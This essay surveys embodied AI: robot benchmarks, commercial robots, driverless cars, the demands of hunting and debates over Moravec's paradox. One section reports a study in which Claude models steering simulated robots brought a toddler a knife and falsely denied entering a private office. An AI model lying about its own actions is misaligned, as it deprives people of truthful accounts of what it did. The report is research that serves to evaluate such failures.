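Giving a robot more time helps in a simulation, where nothing else happens while it plans. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) allowed Astra up to ten times the usual number of actions after it had studied recorded demonstrations. Its success rate on two-armed tasks roughly tripled, to 82%, because it detected mistakes and tried again. The researchers then tested eight real robot setups, including a humanoid and a wheeled robot with arms. Extra attempts helped much less there because a failed movement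 can damage something or leave an object out of reach.

With these real robots, Astra was good at picking things up from a table, and it moved its camera deliberately to see what it needed. It had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long jobs. In a further simulation where time kept running, Astra's observations were sometimes out of date by the time the robot moved. It also left a refrigerator open because it was focused on the next step. The researchers concluded that Astra had largely reached embodied competence but not practical usefulness. Their standard for embodied competence is lower than an ordinary person's ability in unfamiliar places, and their results show that Astra had not reached that ability.

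### Good answers and bad errands

A model that knows what to do in a conversation may not do it when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations. When the situations were described in text, the models nearly always chose a safe and honest course. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

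When a robot fetched the knife, it had often misunderstood its surroundings rather than shown bad manners. The researchers designed the situations to bring out mistakes, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. But they are direct evidence that a good typed answer can give a misleading picture of physical behaviour. Success rates miss these mistakes, because a robot that fetches the knife without dropping it has done the physical part of the job perfectly.

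### Robots at work

Robots in paid work face fewer surprises than household robots, because their owners can choose one job and arrange the workplace around it. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its models. One of them, Ultra, has robots that pack online orders in American warehouses. One robot worked a full shift at a customer's site with 96.4% autonomy, and people intervened remotely for the rest.

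If 96.4% is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after at most 27 robots, and fewer in practice, because two robots would sometimes need help at once. That could work well for a warehouse, but the robot is still far from being a worker who can be left alone, since somebody has to be watching when it gets stuck.

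The second company, Weave, uses robots to fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, where customers' clothes vary in size and fabric. Its remote specialists also step in when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from Weave's robots to the model's early training, interventions per load fell by half, and episodes of repeated failed grasps fell by 42%. Both accounts come from companies that sell robots, and both robots were trained on their particular job.

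Apple's arm and Ultra's packing robot both scored about 96%, but on different measures. Apple's arm completed 96% of its trials at 12 different jobs in a laboratory, slowly and without training for them. Ultra's robot was trained for one kind of job and did 96.4% of it without human help in a working warehouse. A robot that could do varied jobs in a working warehouse at a worker's pace would be much closer to human competence than either.

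### Driverless cars

Driving is a physical skill that machines already perform for the public every day. A driverless car has to see other road users, predict their movements and react within a fraction of a second. Google began testing such cars on public roads in 2009, in the project that became Waymo. In 2020, Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, more than four years before GPT-4.5 passed as human in a three-party test. By spring 2025, it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities.

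Driving data also allow a comparison with people, which most robot tests lack. In Waymo's own analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but it is based on far more experience than any test of a robot arm.

Driverless cars do not have full embodied competence. Waymo's cars operate in areas the company has mapped in detail, and they can ask remote staff for advice when a scene confuses them. A person with a driving licence can drive a rental car in a country they have never visited. Cars also have no hands, and people have spent a century building smooth surfaces, painted lines and traffic signals for them, but have built nothing comparable to help robots do laundry.

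Holson cites Waymo to warn that a product can come long after a demonstration. Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but Phoenix residents could not buy a ride until 2020, and Holson could not until 2024. Most of that time went into making the cars reliable.

### Physical tasks and the four thresholds

Driving is the only task in the table with good evidence of parity. For the other tasks, the judgement rests mainly on the robots' speed, failures or need for helpers, because hardly anyone has given people the same job under the same conditions.

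| Task | One demonstration | Stated average success rate | Parity with an ordinary person | Reliability in unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, sorting and placing objects on a table | Yes | 96% in the trials by Bagherieh and colleagues | No, because it takes minutes | Not shown outside laboratories |
| Fitting a puzzle piece into its recess | Yes | 10%, according to 机器之心 | No | No |
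| Varied household chores | Yes, for most of Holson's challenges | 52% after training by Physical Intelligence | No | Some tidying in new homes, with no success rate |
| Loading a dishwasher with a simulated humanoid | Yes | About 6% across the models that Artificial Analysis tested | No | No |
| Packing online orders | Yes | 96.4% autonomy in one shift | Not shown, and people still step in | No, because the robot has training for the job |
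| Driving a taxi | Yes, by 2009 | In daily public service since 2020 | Yes for injury crashes, on Waymo's figures | Only within mapped areas |

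## What does hunting require, and which parts can machines do?

A person who hunts for food has to find an animal, get close enough to kill it and carry the meat home. Machines can do parts of this. Software recognises animals in photographs, and legged robots can walk mountain trails. But SlugBot, COTSbot and RangerBot, three robots built to hunt animals, targeted slugs and starfish, which move too slowly to escape.

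### How people hunt

Hunters often notice signs of an animal before they see it. Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006), in *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, asked Tsimane hunters in the Bolivian Amazon about four kinds of sign: smells, sounds, droppings, and traces of movement such as footprints or disturbed undergrowth.

The hunter then has to work out where the animal went. Louis Liebenberg, an expert on tracking, studied how !Xo and /Gwi hunters do this in the Kalahari, a dry, sandy region of Botswana. In *Persistence Hunting by Modern Hunter-Gatherers* (2006), he distinguishes two methods. In systematic tracking, the hunter follows footprints that are fairly easy to see. On hard ground or among thick plants, the hunter needs speculative tracking, which means guessing what the animal is doing, predicting where it is heading, and looking for prints there. Liebenberg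 compares this to how scientists form and test hypotheses.

When a herd of kudu (a large antelope) flees, for example, trackers check both sides of the trail for prints that lead away from it, because the weakest animal usually leaves the herd to hide when it starts to tire. Its prints also change, because a tired kudu takes shorter strides and kicks up more sand.

A hunter with a bow must get within about 25 to 30 metres without scaring the animal, and he usually has only one shot. Liebenberg recorded 41 attempts with bow and arrow, and two succeeded. Even after a hit, the hunter may have to follow the wounded animal for hours or days.

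The alternative is to outlast the animal. In a persistence hunt, men chase a kudu through the hottest part of the day, at up to 42 °C. The kudu outruns them and rests in the shade, and they have to find it and make it run again before it recovers. People keep cool by sweating as they run, but the kudu overheats until it collapses or stands still. A hunter then kills it with a spear. The successful hunts that Liebenberg timed took two to five hours, and the longest covered about 35 km.

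Hunters who gave up had usually lost the tracks. In October 2001 a hunter named Karoha chased a kudu for almost five hours. Its prints joined those of other kudu, and he had to go back to find where it had turned away. He finally lost the trail in a herd of eland, another large antelope.

Half of the ten persistence hunts that Liebenberg lists succeeded. He prefers a rate of 80%, based on four successes in five hunts, because the men would not have tried the other five without a film crew. Both figures come from very few hunts by three runners. The method is also unusual. Lieberman, Bramble and colleagues (2007) were answering critics who said that modern hunter-gatherers rarely hunt by endurance running, and Liebenberg thought Karoha might be the last man in the central Kalahari still doing it.

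Hunters also have to carry the meat home. A kudu weighs about 230 kg, and roughly half of that is edible, which is more than one person can carry. Tsimane hunters mostly kill smaller animals. The collared peccaries they killed, which look like small pigs, weighed about 12 kg on average, though the tapirs weighed about 88 kg.

### Age, strength and learning

If hunting depended mainly on strength, men would hunt best at the age when they were strongest. Gurven and colleagues tested this by interviewing 59 Tsimane men every other day between October 2002 and July 2003. The men described 420 trips, on which they killed 654 animals. The researchers also measured the strength of men and boys in a wider group of villages.

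| Measure | Age at which it peaks |
|---|---|
| Signs of animals noticed per hour | mid-20s |
| Physical strength | 29 |
| Animals encountered per hour | 37 |
| Chance of killing an animal | 39 |
| Calories of meat per hour of hunting | about 45 |

Men kept getting better at finding and killing animals for about ten years after their strength peaked, and their meat returns rose for even longer. Gurven and colleagues concluded that the hardest part of hunting is finding an animal and getting into position for a good shot before it escapes. Marksmanship does not explain the improvement, since a man's weight predicted his score in archery contests better than his age did. Even at the easier target, only 19% of arrows hit squarely.

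A year of extra practice may not be enough to learn this. Gurven and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Paraguay, in which researchers paid young Ache men for every animal they killed over 13 months. The men spent much more time hunting but did not catch more per hour.

The Tsimane results have two weaknesses. The researchers compared men of different ages instead of following the same men as they aged. Weight tends to rise with age, and when the researchers included both in one analysis of meat returns, neither had a clear effect of its own.

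A much larger comparison, *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020), found an earlier peak. It combined about 23,000 records from more than 1,800 hunters at 40 sites around the world. The average hunter's skill peaked at 33, close to the age at which strength levels off. Skill had already reached 89% of its maximum at 18 and didn't fall below that level until after 56. The average peak age ranged from 24 at two sites to 45 at another.

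The figure for 18-year-olds is less certain than the peak because only 7% of the observations came from people under 20, according to *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*. Still, *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) cites the comparison as a reason to revise the older view that hunters need decades to reach full skill.

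When hunters' skill peaks long after their strength, that is evidence of learning, because something other than the body must still be improving. A short gap isn't evidence against learning, though, because knowledge and strength may grow together. Koster and colleagues note that knowledge of plants and animals levels off at about the same age as strength. Tsimane boys hear hundreds of hours of hunting stories before they seriously start to hunt, and an 18-year-old may already have years of practice. A robot can be built as strong as an adult, but it still needs some substitute for those years of learning.

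### The same steps for machines

Software is already good at recognising animals in pictures from camera traps, which photograph whatever passes in front of them. *Cross-Modal Corroboration for Annotation-Free Wildlife Monitoring* (2026) describes BioCLIP 2, a model trained on 214 million biological images, which can recognise many species without extra training on each one. But a hunter also has to decide where to look, and with a camera trap a person makes that decision when choosing where to put it.

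Researchers have done less work on tracks. *OpenAnimalTracks* (Shinoda and Shiohara, 2024) introduced the first public set of labelled animal footprints, with 3,579 images of 18 species. *AnimalClue* (Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) expanded this to 968 species and added other traces, such as droppings, bones and feathers. It still called animal tracking underexplored, because so little public data existed.

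A persistence hunter also needs to tell one animal's prints from another's when the kudu he is chasing rejoins its herd. *PawPrint* (2025) introduced a simpler version of this problem, using 933 footprints from 13 dogs and 7 cats. In a second set of footprints, models learn the prints of 12 dogs on sand and clay, then must recognise them on other surfaces such as rock and snow.

All three projects start with a photograph of a trace that somebody has already found. A tracker has to find the next trace, which requires both eyesight and reasoning, and the reasoning depends on seeing the prints. Language models may be able to do much of the reasoning, since Liebenberg's speculative tracking resembles inference that people often write down. They are less reliable at seeing, even on visual questions that people find easy.

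Legged robots have become good at crossing rough ground. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026), a robot made two long hikes in the Swiss Alps, over gravel, rocks and forest paths. It walked without help 96.7% of the time, and people had to step in twice to keep it safe around construction sites on the trail. Another robot spent six months in trials that included forest with dense plants, exposed roots and fallen logs, according to *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026).

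Keeping up with a hunter is harder. On his successful hunts, Karoha averaged 6 to 10 km an hour for three and a half to five hours, in soft sand and extreme heat. The humanoid in *SSR* (2026) walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep, about 2 km an hour. The four-legged robot that researchers tested in forests reached about 15 km an hour, but only for a moment on an indoor course. In *Botany Meets Robotics in Alpine Scree Monitoring* (2025), researchers limited a robot to about 3 km an hour on loose mountain rock for safety and kept it off the steepest snow and ice.

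None of these robots was following an animal. A robot on a persistence hunt would have to run for hours while reading the ground for tracks and choosing between trails. Military drones can already chase moving targets from the air, but a hunter also has to bring back food.

Butchering the carcass would also be hard for a machine. Slaughterhouses have machines that make some of the cuts, but those carcasses arrive on a line in a known position, while a hunter cuts up an animal where it fell. Skin and meat are also soft and slippery, and robots still have trouble handling soft things like towels and T-shirts. Carrying the meat is probably the easiest part to mechanise, at least where a vehicle can reach it.

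### Robots that catch animals

Around 2000, engineers at the University of the West of England in Bristol designed SlugBot, a robot predator meant to live on what it caught. They used hunting as a test of independence, not as a comparison with conversation. They wrote that most robots still needed people to charge their batteries or push them when they got stuck, while even the simplest animals look after themselves. They thought catching moving prey was more technically interesting than grazing on plants.

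UWE's *SlugBot* describes a robot designed to catch slugs, chosen because its builders did not expect to match "a cheetah chasing a zebra". Slugs are slow and have no hard shell or skeleton, and a wheat field can have up to 200 per square metre. To save energy, the robot would drive as little as possible and use a 1.5-metre arm to find and pick up the slugs around it. It would then carry them to a fixed station and recharge there. Under red light, slugs looked bright against dark leaves. Stones looked bright too, so the software picked out long, thin shapes and ignored round ones.

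Kelly and Melhuish (2001), in *SlugBot*, describe trials of the robot hunting and catching slugs in field-like conditions. UWE's *Towards True Robot Autonomy* reports less progress by the time the project ended in May 2001. The robot could detect and "almost collect" a plastic slug in the laboratory. It could not navigate, and the engineers had only started work on the fuel cell that would turn slugs into electricity, so SlugBot never fed itself.

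COTSbot did kill animals in the wild. Engineers at Queensland University of Technology built this underwater robot to control crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral on the Great Barrier Reef. In 2005 their software could recognise the starfish with about 67% accuracy, but killing one took an injection into each of its roughly 20 arms. Smithsonian magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* quotes Matthew Dunbabin, who led the work, as saying this was "impossible for a robotic system". In 2014, scientists found that a single injection of bile salts was enough.

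The chemical discovery made the robot practical. Its accuracy came from better image recognition software, which the engineers trained on pictures from cameras that divers wore. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* gives a detection accuracy of 99.4%. At first, people checked each starfish through the robot's camera and approved each injection, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. Later the robot worked alone while the researchers watched.

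The reef suits this kind of robot. The water is clear, and the robot can search in straight lines about a metre above the coral. When it sees a starfish, it drops a little, injects it and rises again in about five seconds. The starfish does not flee, and nobody needs the body. Starfish deep in the coral are harder because the needle could get stuck. ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* reports that the plan was to leave those to divers with hooks.

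QUT introduced RangerBot, a smaller and cheaper successor, in 2018. Dunbabin had five working robots and described them as tools to extend control programmes, not replace them. The Reef Authority's *Crown-of-thorns Starfish Control Program* (2025) still described manual culling by teams of divers. The divers had killed more than 1.4 million starfish since 2012 in over 155,000 hours of diving, or about nine an hour.

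A machine with no intelligence can catch animals. Liebenberg roughly estimates that snares bring in about 5 kg of meat per day of hunting, as much as persistence hunting does. A snare can't see or move, so the person who sets it has to know where animals will walk. A machine that catches an animal is therefore weak evidence of embodied competence, unless it also has to deal with unfamiliar places and animals that try to escape.

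### Five steps at 80%

A hunting robot must find an animal, follow it, get close, kill it and bring it home. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes about 33% of its hunts (0.8⁵). It would need to succeed about 96% of the time at each step to complete 80% of its hunts. One weak step can make most hunts fail. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at four steps but only 10% of the time at the fifth completes fewer than one in ten hunts.

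Multiplying the success rates of each step in a hunt gives the overall success rate if each rate counts only the attempts that got through the earlier steps. Tsimane hunters pursued 89% of the animals they encountered and killed 61% of those they pursued. Multiplying these rates gives 54%, close to the 55% of encounters that Gurven and colleagues found ended in a kill. The result can be wrong when someone tests each step separately and assumes the steps are independent.

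One reason is that good conditions help with every step at once, so the steps tend to succeed together. Suppose the robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time on good days and 65% on bad days, with equal numbers of each. Its average is still 80% per step, but it completes about 77% of hunts on good days and 12% on bad ones, or 44% overall.

The robot also completes more hunts if it gets a second try at each step. If the two tries are independent, an 80% success rate at each step becomes 96%, and the robot completes about 82% of its hunts. Liebenberg gives a similar explanation for why persistence hunting succeeds more often than bow hunting. A runner who loses the trail can go back and look for it, while an archer who misses has probably lost the animal. But runners eventually have to stop. Karoha once hunted for more than six and a half hours before leaving the trail for the next day.

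Dependence can also lower the total. A robot that gets better at spotting starfish will find more of those hidden deep in the coral, which are the hardest to inject. If engineers measured its aim only on exposed starfish, multiplying the two rates would overstate the robot's overall success rate.

For the same reason, nobody can estimate a robot's chance of completing a hunt by multiplying the best results for each part. The 96.7% from the Alps is a share of walking time, and the 99.4% from the reef is the accuracy of image recognition. They come from different robots, and neither test involved prey that runs away.

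### Knowing that and knowing how

A judge in a Turing test could ask what to do when a kudu's tracks disappear into a herd. A language model could answer well, because Liebenberg has published the answer. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle called this kind of knowledge "knowing that", which covers facts or rules a person can state. He contrasted it with "knowing how", which a person shows by doing something well.

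In a 1945 lecture and in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle argued against the view that skilled action consists of thinking of the right rule and then following it. People can also choose and apply rules well or badly, and if doing that well always required another rule, nobody could ever begin. A tracker may know to look for prints leaving the trail, but he still has to recognise a faint mark in the sand as one of those prints, and more rules about marks would leave him with the same problem.

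In August 1990, the year he published *The Art of Tracking*, Liebenberg ran with the hunters as they chased a kudu. He concentrated so hard on the animal that he did not notice he was overheating, and by the time he caught up with !Nate, the leading runner, he had stopped sweating. The hunters saw at once that he was getting heat stroke, and !Nate ran 8 km back to camp for help. Afterwards they explained that a hunter must keep comparing the state of his own body with the animal's. Liebenberg wrote this down, so a language model can now give the same advice, although it has no body to compare with the animal's.

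Some evidence suggests that knowing more facts does not make people better foragers. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* found that people with more ecological knowledge did not bring back more food. The knowledge may still be useful. Perhaps nearly everyone there knew enough, and differences in how much food they brought back came from something else.

In Ryle's terms, a language model that holds a convincing conversation knows how to converse, as a person does, at least if performance is the standard. It learned by practising on text, not by memorising rules of conversation. Its answer to the judge's question therefore demonstrates a real skill, but that skill is talking about hunting. Predicting the next word in a hunting story gives a model no practice at keeping its footing in soft sand.

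Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected this distinction in 2001, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. On their view, a person who knows how to track an animal knows that a particular method is a way to track it, and grasps this fact in a practical form. But if that practical grasp comes from practice, a model could read every book about hunting and still lack it.

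A more serious objection is that the model may know how to hunt and lack only a body. When Liebenberg published his paper, !Nate was no longer fit enough to run down a kudu, but he still knew how. If a language model were in the same position, it would need only a good enough robot body. There is some support for this idea, since Claude Opus 5.5 worked out how to pick up awkward objects with robot arms without training on the task. But in July 2026, the language models steering a robot dog could not find their way around an office corridor.

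## Is movement harder than talk because evolution worked on it longer?

Machines learned to talk before they could move about competently. A popular explanation is that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, whereas human language is very recent. That difference in age is real and may partly explain why movement is hard to build. But Hans Moravec, the roboticist who made the explanation famous, expected machines to master conversation last, along with movement.

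### What Moravec claimed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. His comparison didn't include conversation, and a one-year-old would be a strange standard for it because children that age know only a few words.

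The contrast came from laboratory experience. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 computers could prove geometry theorems, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. When researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and they often failed completely. By 1991 Moravec's university had built chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that found and moved ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

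Moravec attributed this to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, but they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

Moravec's example was the calculation of pi. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits after several years of work. Every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits during a few months of testing. Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

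### Why easy tasks look easy

Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, had come to a similar view by building a robot that stacked children's blocks. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, describes the work, which he began with Seymour Papert at MIT in the 1960s. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, including some to find the edges of blocks, some to recognise its own hand, and others to check by touch that things were where they appeared to be. Even the common-sense rule against taking blocks from a tower to make it taller turned out to be complicated. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

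Minsky's remark explains why researchers were surprised, but not why seeing and moving are hard, because a process can be both unconscious and simple. The remark also applies to conversation, since people choose words and follow grammar without noticing how they do it. It would therefore have led researchers to expect conversation to be hard to build too, and it was, with 59 years passing between ELIZA and GPT-4.5's success in the three-party test. But we can't use lack of awareness to predict whether talking or walking will take longer to build, because people do both without knowing how.

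### What evolution could have passed on

Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" of the world. Ege Erdil revised this idea in an essay for Epoch AI, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), arguing that the genome is too small for evolution to have filled the brain with experience the way training fills a neural network.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of DNA, which would take 750 megabytes at two bits each. Erdil puts the genome's size at about 400 megabytes, but even 750 megabytes is about 130,000 times too small to hold those strengths. The genes shaped by evolution can therefore describe the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some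 instincts, but each person has to set most of the connections by learning.

Moravec (1998) had noted the same mismatch in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*: an insect's genome is large enough to specify every connection among its about 100,000 neurons, while people have 100 billion neurons and only a few billion bits of genome.

The size argument shows that genes cannot specify the connections one by one, but they could still specify many of them with a few short rules. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so it must inherit much of what it needs to walk. Erdil allows for such instincts, which would give evolution an even larger role in movement than his argument requires.

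Erdil next estimates how much computation a brain uses while it learns:

1. Each of the 10¹⁴ synapses passes on a signal between one and 100 times a second, and each signal counts as roughly one operation.
2. The brain therefore performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single H100, a chip that developers use to train AI.
3. A person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds before the age of 30.
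4. Learning over that time therefore takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations.

Moravec reached a roughly similar rate by a different method. He estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which comes to 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts that he began with 10¹² in the 1970s and had reached 10¹³ by the mid-1980s. His 10¹⁴ estimate matches the bottom of Erdil's range, but the top of that range is 100 times higher.

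Erdil argues that the brain must have better methods than AI for some skills. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so if they also learned as efficiently, they would be better than people at everything, which they are not. The brain has no such advantage in reading, because many language models can take in 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them.

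Erdil expects the brain's methods to be best where a skill is very old and has mattered a lot for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first. Basic communication is old, but Erdil thinks evolution did little to improve it before human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others communicate badly. He is therefore not surprised that engineers built fluent chatbots before autonomous robots.

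Some linguists would dispute Erdil's account of language. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) defend the view that language is a complex adaptation for communication that evolved piecemeal. Such an adaptation usually needs a long period of selection, so language may have undergone much more selection than Erdil assumes. He could accept this and still point out that movement is far older.

A more serious difficulty is that Erdil's comparison of data holds for text but may not hold for movement. A language model is trained on far more text than any person reads, but a robot may have had much less practice at handling objects than a child. If so, lack of practice could explain the robot's clumsiness even if its learning method were as good as the brain's.

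Erdil's argument is also somewhat circular. More time helps evolution only if a better design is possible. He infers that evolution did find much better designs from AI's continued poor performance at some tasks, which is what he set out to explain. He partly concedes the problem, calling this poor performance a reason but "not decisive evidence".

### Do large differences between people mark the easier tasks?

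Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil proposes looking at how much people differ in it. Where selection has been strong for a long time, nearly everyone should perform at close to the same high level. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than other people's, but one mathematician may be ten times more productive than another. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of the rest. Erdil argues that there has been little selection for the skills these tasks require, so machines should take them over earlier. He would compare only people with equal training, and he treats the result as one signal among many.

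In December 2024 he expected early automation of abstract mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and digital art, and large parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it needs dexterity.

Two years later, mathematics fits his forecast well. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Programming fits too, since by November 2026 models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding. The programming forecast was safer, because language models were already writing useful code in 2024.

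The manual trades also fit this pattern so far. Few researchers have tested robots on plumbing or engine repair, but robots still rarely manage to load a dishwasher, so they are not ready to repair one. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which tested general AI models on simulated robot tasks, concludes that besides planning well, a model must understand the robot's body, interpret what the camera shows, and notice when the arm has not followed a command. Plumbing requires the same abilities, often in a cramped space.

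Erdil's forecasts held up better than the use of differences in human skill as a sign of what machines will master early. Surgeons with the same training can differ a great deal in skill, which alone might suggest that machines will take over surgery early. Erdil puts surgery late because it needs fine movement, so he relied on the age of the skill when the two signals disagreed. Driving also fits his argument poorly. Most adults learn to drive adequately, and driving depends on sight and quick reactions, so both signals suggest that it would be automated late. Yet Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in 2020, long before AI was settling conjectures that had defeated mathematicians.

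Conversation, which nearly everyone can do, looks like another exception only because AI was held to a lower standard there than in mathematics. GPT-4.5 had to match ordinary people, whereas the models that proved the conjecture did something the best mathematicians had failed to do. If the standard is an ordinary person in both cases, machines met it in mathematics decades before they met it in conversation, which fits Erdil's sign.

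However, the sign would often seem to work even if evolution had nothing to do with it. When the best performers are far ahead of typical ones, the typical person sets a low standard, which a machine can pass early while remaining far behind the best. Most people cannot solve calculus problems at all, so a program from the 1960s could beat them. The proofs of 2026 are better evidence for Erdil because they meet the standard set by the best performers.

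### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful, as he explained in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay for the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. His main complaint is that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Researchers instead cite the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four possible groups. The table uses Narayanan's examples.

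| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered ancient scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like tic-tac-toe without anyone writing about it, and serious researchers avoid problems on which nobody is making progress. Researchers are interested in soccer because human players show that it can be done, and in web search because it is useful.

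A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, 250 in each group, so that difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. If researchers discuss every task in the soccer and web-search groups but only one in ten of the others, they will discuss 550 tasks, and 500 of them (91%) will seem to confirm the paradox.

Part of this objection is older than Moravec's book. Allen Newell (1983), who helped found AI, wrote a history of the field's disputes in which he called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and that abilities people share with animals are hard. He traced the belief to a split between two groups of researchers in the 1950s. One group worked on recognising speech and images, using continuous quantities, and the other wrote programs that manipulated symbols to play games and prove theorems. The symbol group thought recognition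 was intellectually shallow, and according to Newell, the myth grew out of that attitude.

Narayanan's second example of poor prediction is computer vision. Researchers cited it as a typical hard problem until 2012 or 2013, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but the improvement also required using graphics chips, which can do many calculations at once.

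Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs reason well where the rules are complete, as in chess, but break down in ordinary life because they lack common sense. Common sense is supposedly hard for AI, so reasoning about the real world can't be easy. Narayanan suggests that reasoning may build on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and that abstract reasoning isn't a separate skill a machine could acquire without that foundation. The limits may also come from a lack of fast, accurate feedback rather than from biology. A chess program can play millions of games and find out at once who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

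Narayanan thinks the paradox does harm in two ways. Some people expect superhuman scientists and chief executives soon because they believe reasoning is easy for machines, while those who believe robotics is hard assume that manual jobs are safe. He would rather governments prepare for technologies that have already arrived, such as driverless cars, since new technologies usually spread slowly.

### Which of his examples have changed?

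Several of Narayanan's examples changed within a year. He wrote that AI reasoning able to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and science was "still very much unsolved". Models have since done mathematics that experts could not. This does not refute his claim about law, because a computer can check a proof but not a legal argument. Models also designed useless tests for METR, which supports his view of open-ended work.

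He also cited NP-complete problems, a large class of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. He wrote that there are strong mathematical reasons to think they will always be hard for AI. In October 2026 AI models removed one of those reasons by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that one such problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A method that beats exponential time can still be very slow, and nobody knows whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions.

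AI has made less progress on undeciphered scripts. AFP reported in October 2026 that people using AI had solved dozens of historical ciphers, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. But a cipher usually hides a language that somebody can read, while an ancient script may record one that nobody knows. Soccer still looks hard for robots, which are slow at much simpler tasks.

Robotics has moved in the direction he warned about. Leet and colleagues found that between July and October 2026, the performance of language models on their six tasks with real robot arms doubled about every 54 days, while the lowest cost of running them fell to less than a sixth of what it had been. The models started from a low level, and the period was only four months. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that the paradox means robots will improve slowly.

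### The best reply to Narayanan

Moravec compared reasoning with perception and movement. He did not claim that everything hard for people is easy for machines, as a reader who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology also pointed out. Stock prices and tic-tac-toe are therefore irrelevant to his comparison. Selective attention can explain why researchers rarely mention tic-tac-toe, but it cannot explain why computers mastered chess decades before they could reliably pick up the pieces, because researchers worked on both problems.

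Another reader offered an explanation that does not depend on evolution. The position of the pieces on a chessboard fits into 32 bytes (64 squares at four bits each), but no practical amount of storage could hold the full physical state of a flower. The comparison is a little unfair, because a robot can pick a flower without knowing its full state. But the robot has to find out which details matter, while a chess program is given them in advance.

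The history of computer vision also supports Moravec more than Narayanan allows. Moravec thought perception was hard largely because it needs a huge amount of computation. He complained that AI researchers had worked with computers of about the same power, a million instructions a second, from 1960 to 1990. So a sudden improvement in object recognition once researchers began using much faster chips is roughly what he would have expected.

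Narayanan's argument against the claim's usefulness is stronger. The narrow claim may be true, but it includes no dates, and it did not help anyone foresee how much object recognition would improve in 2012.

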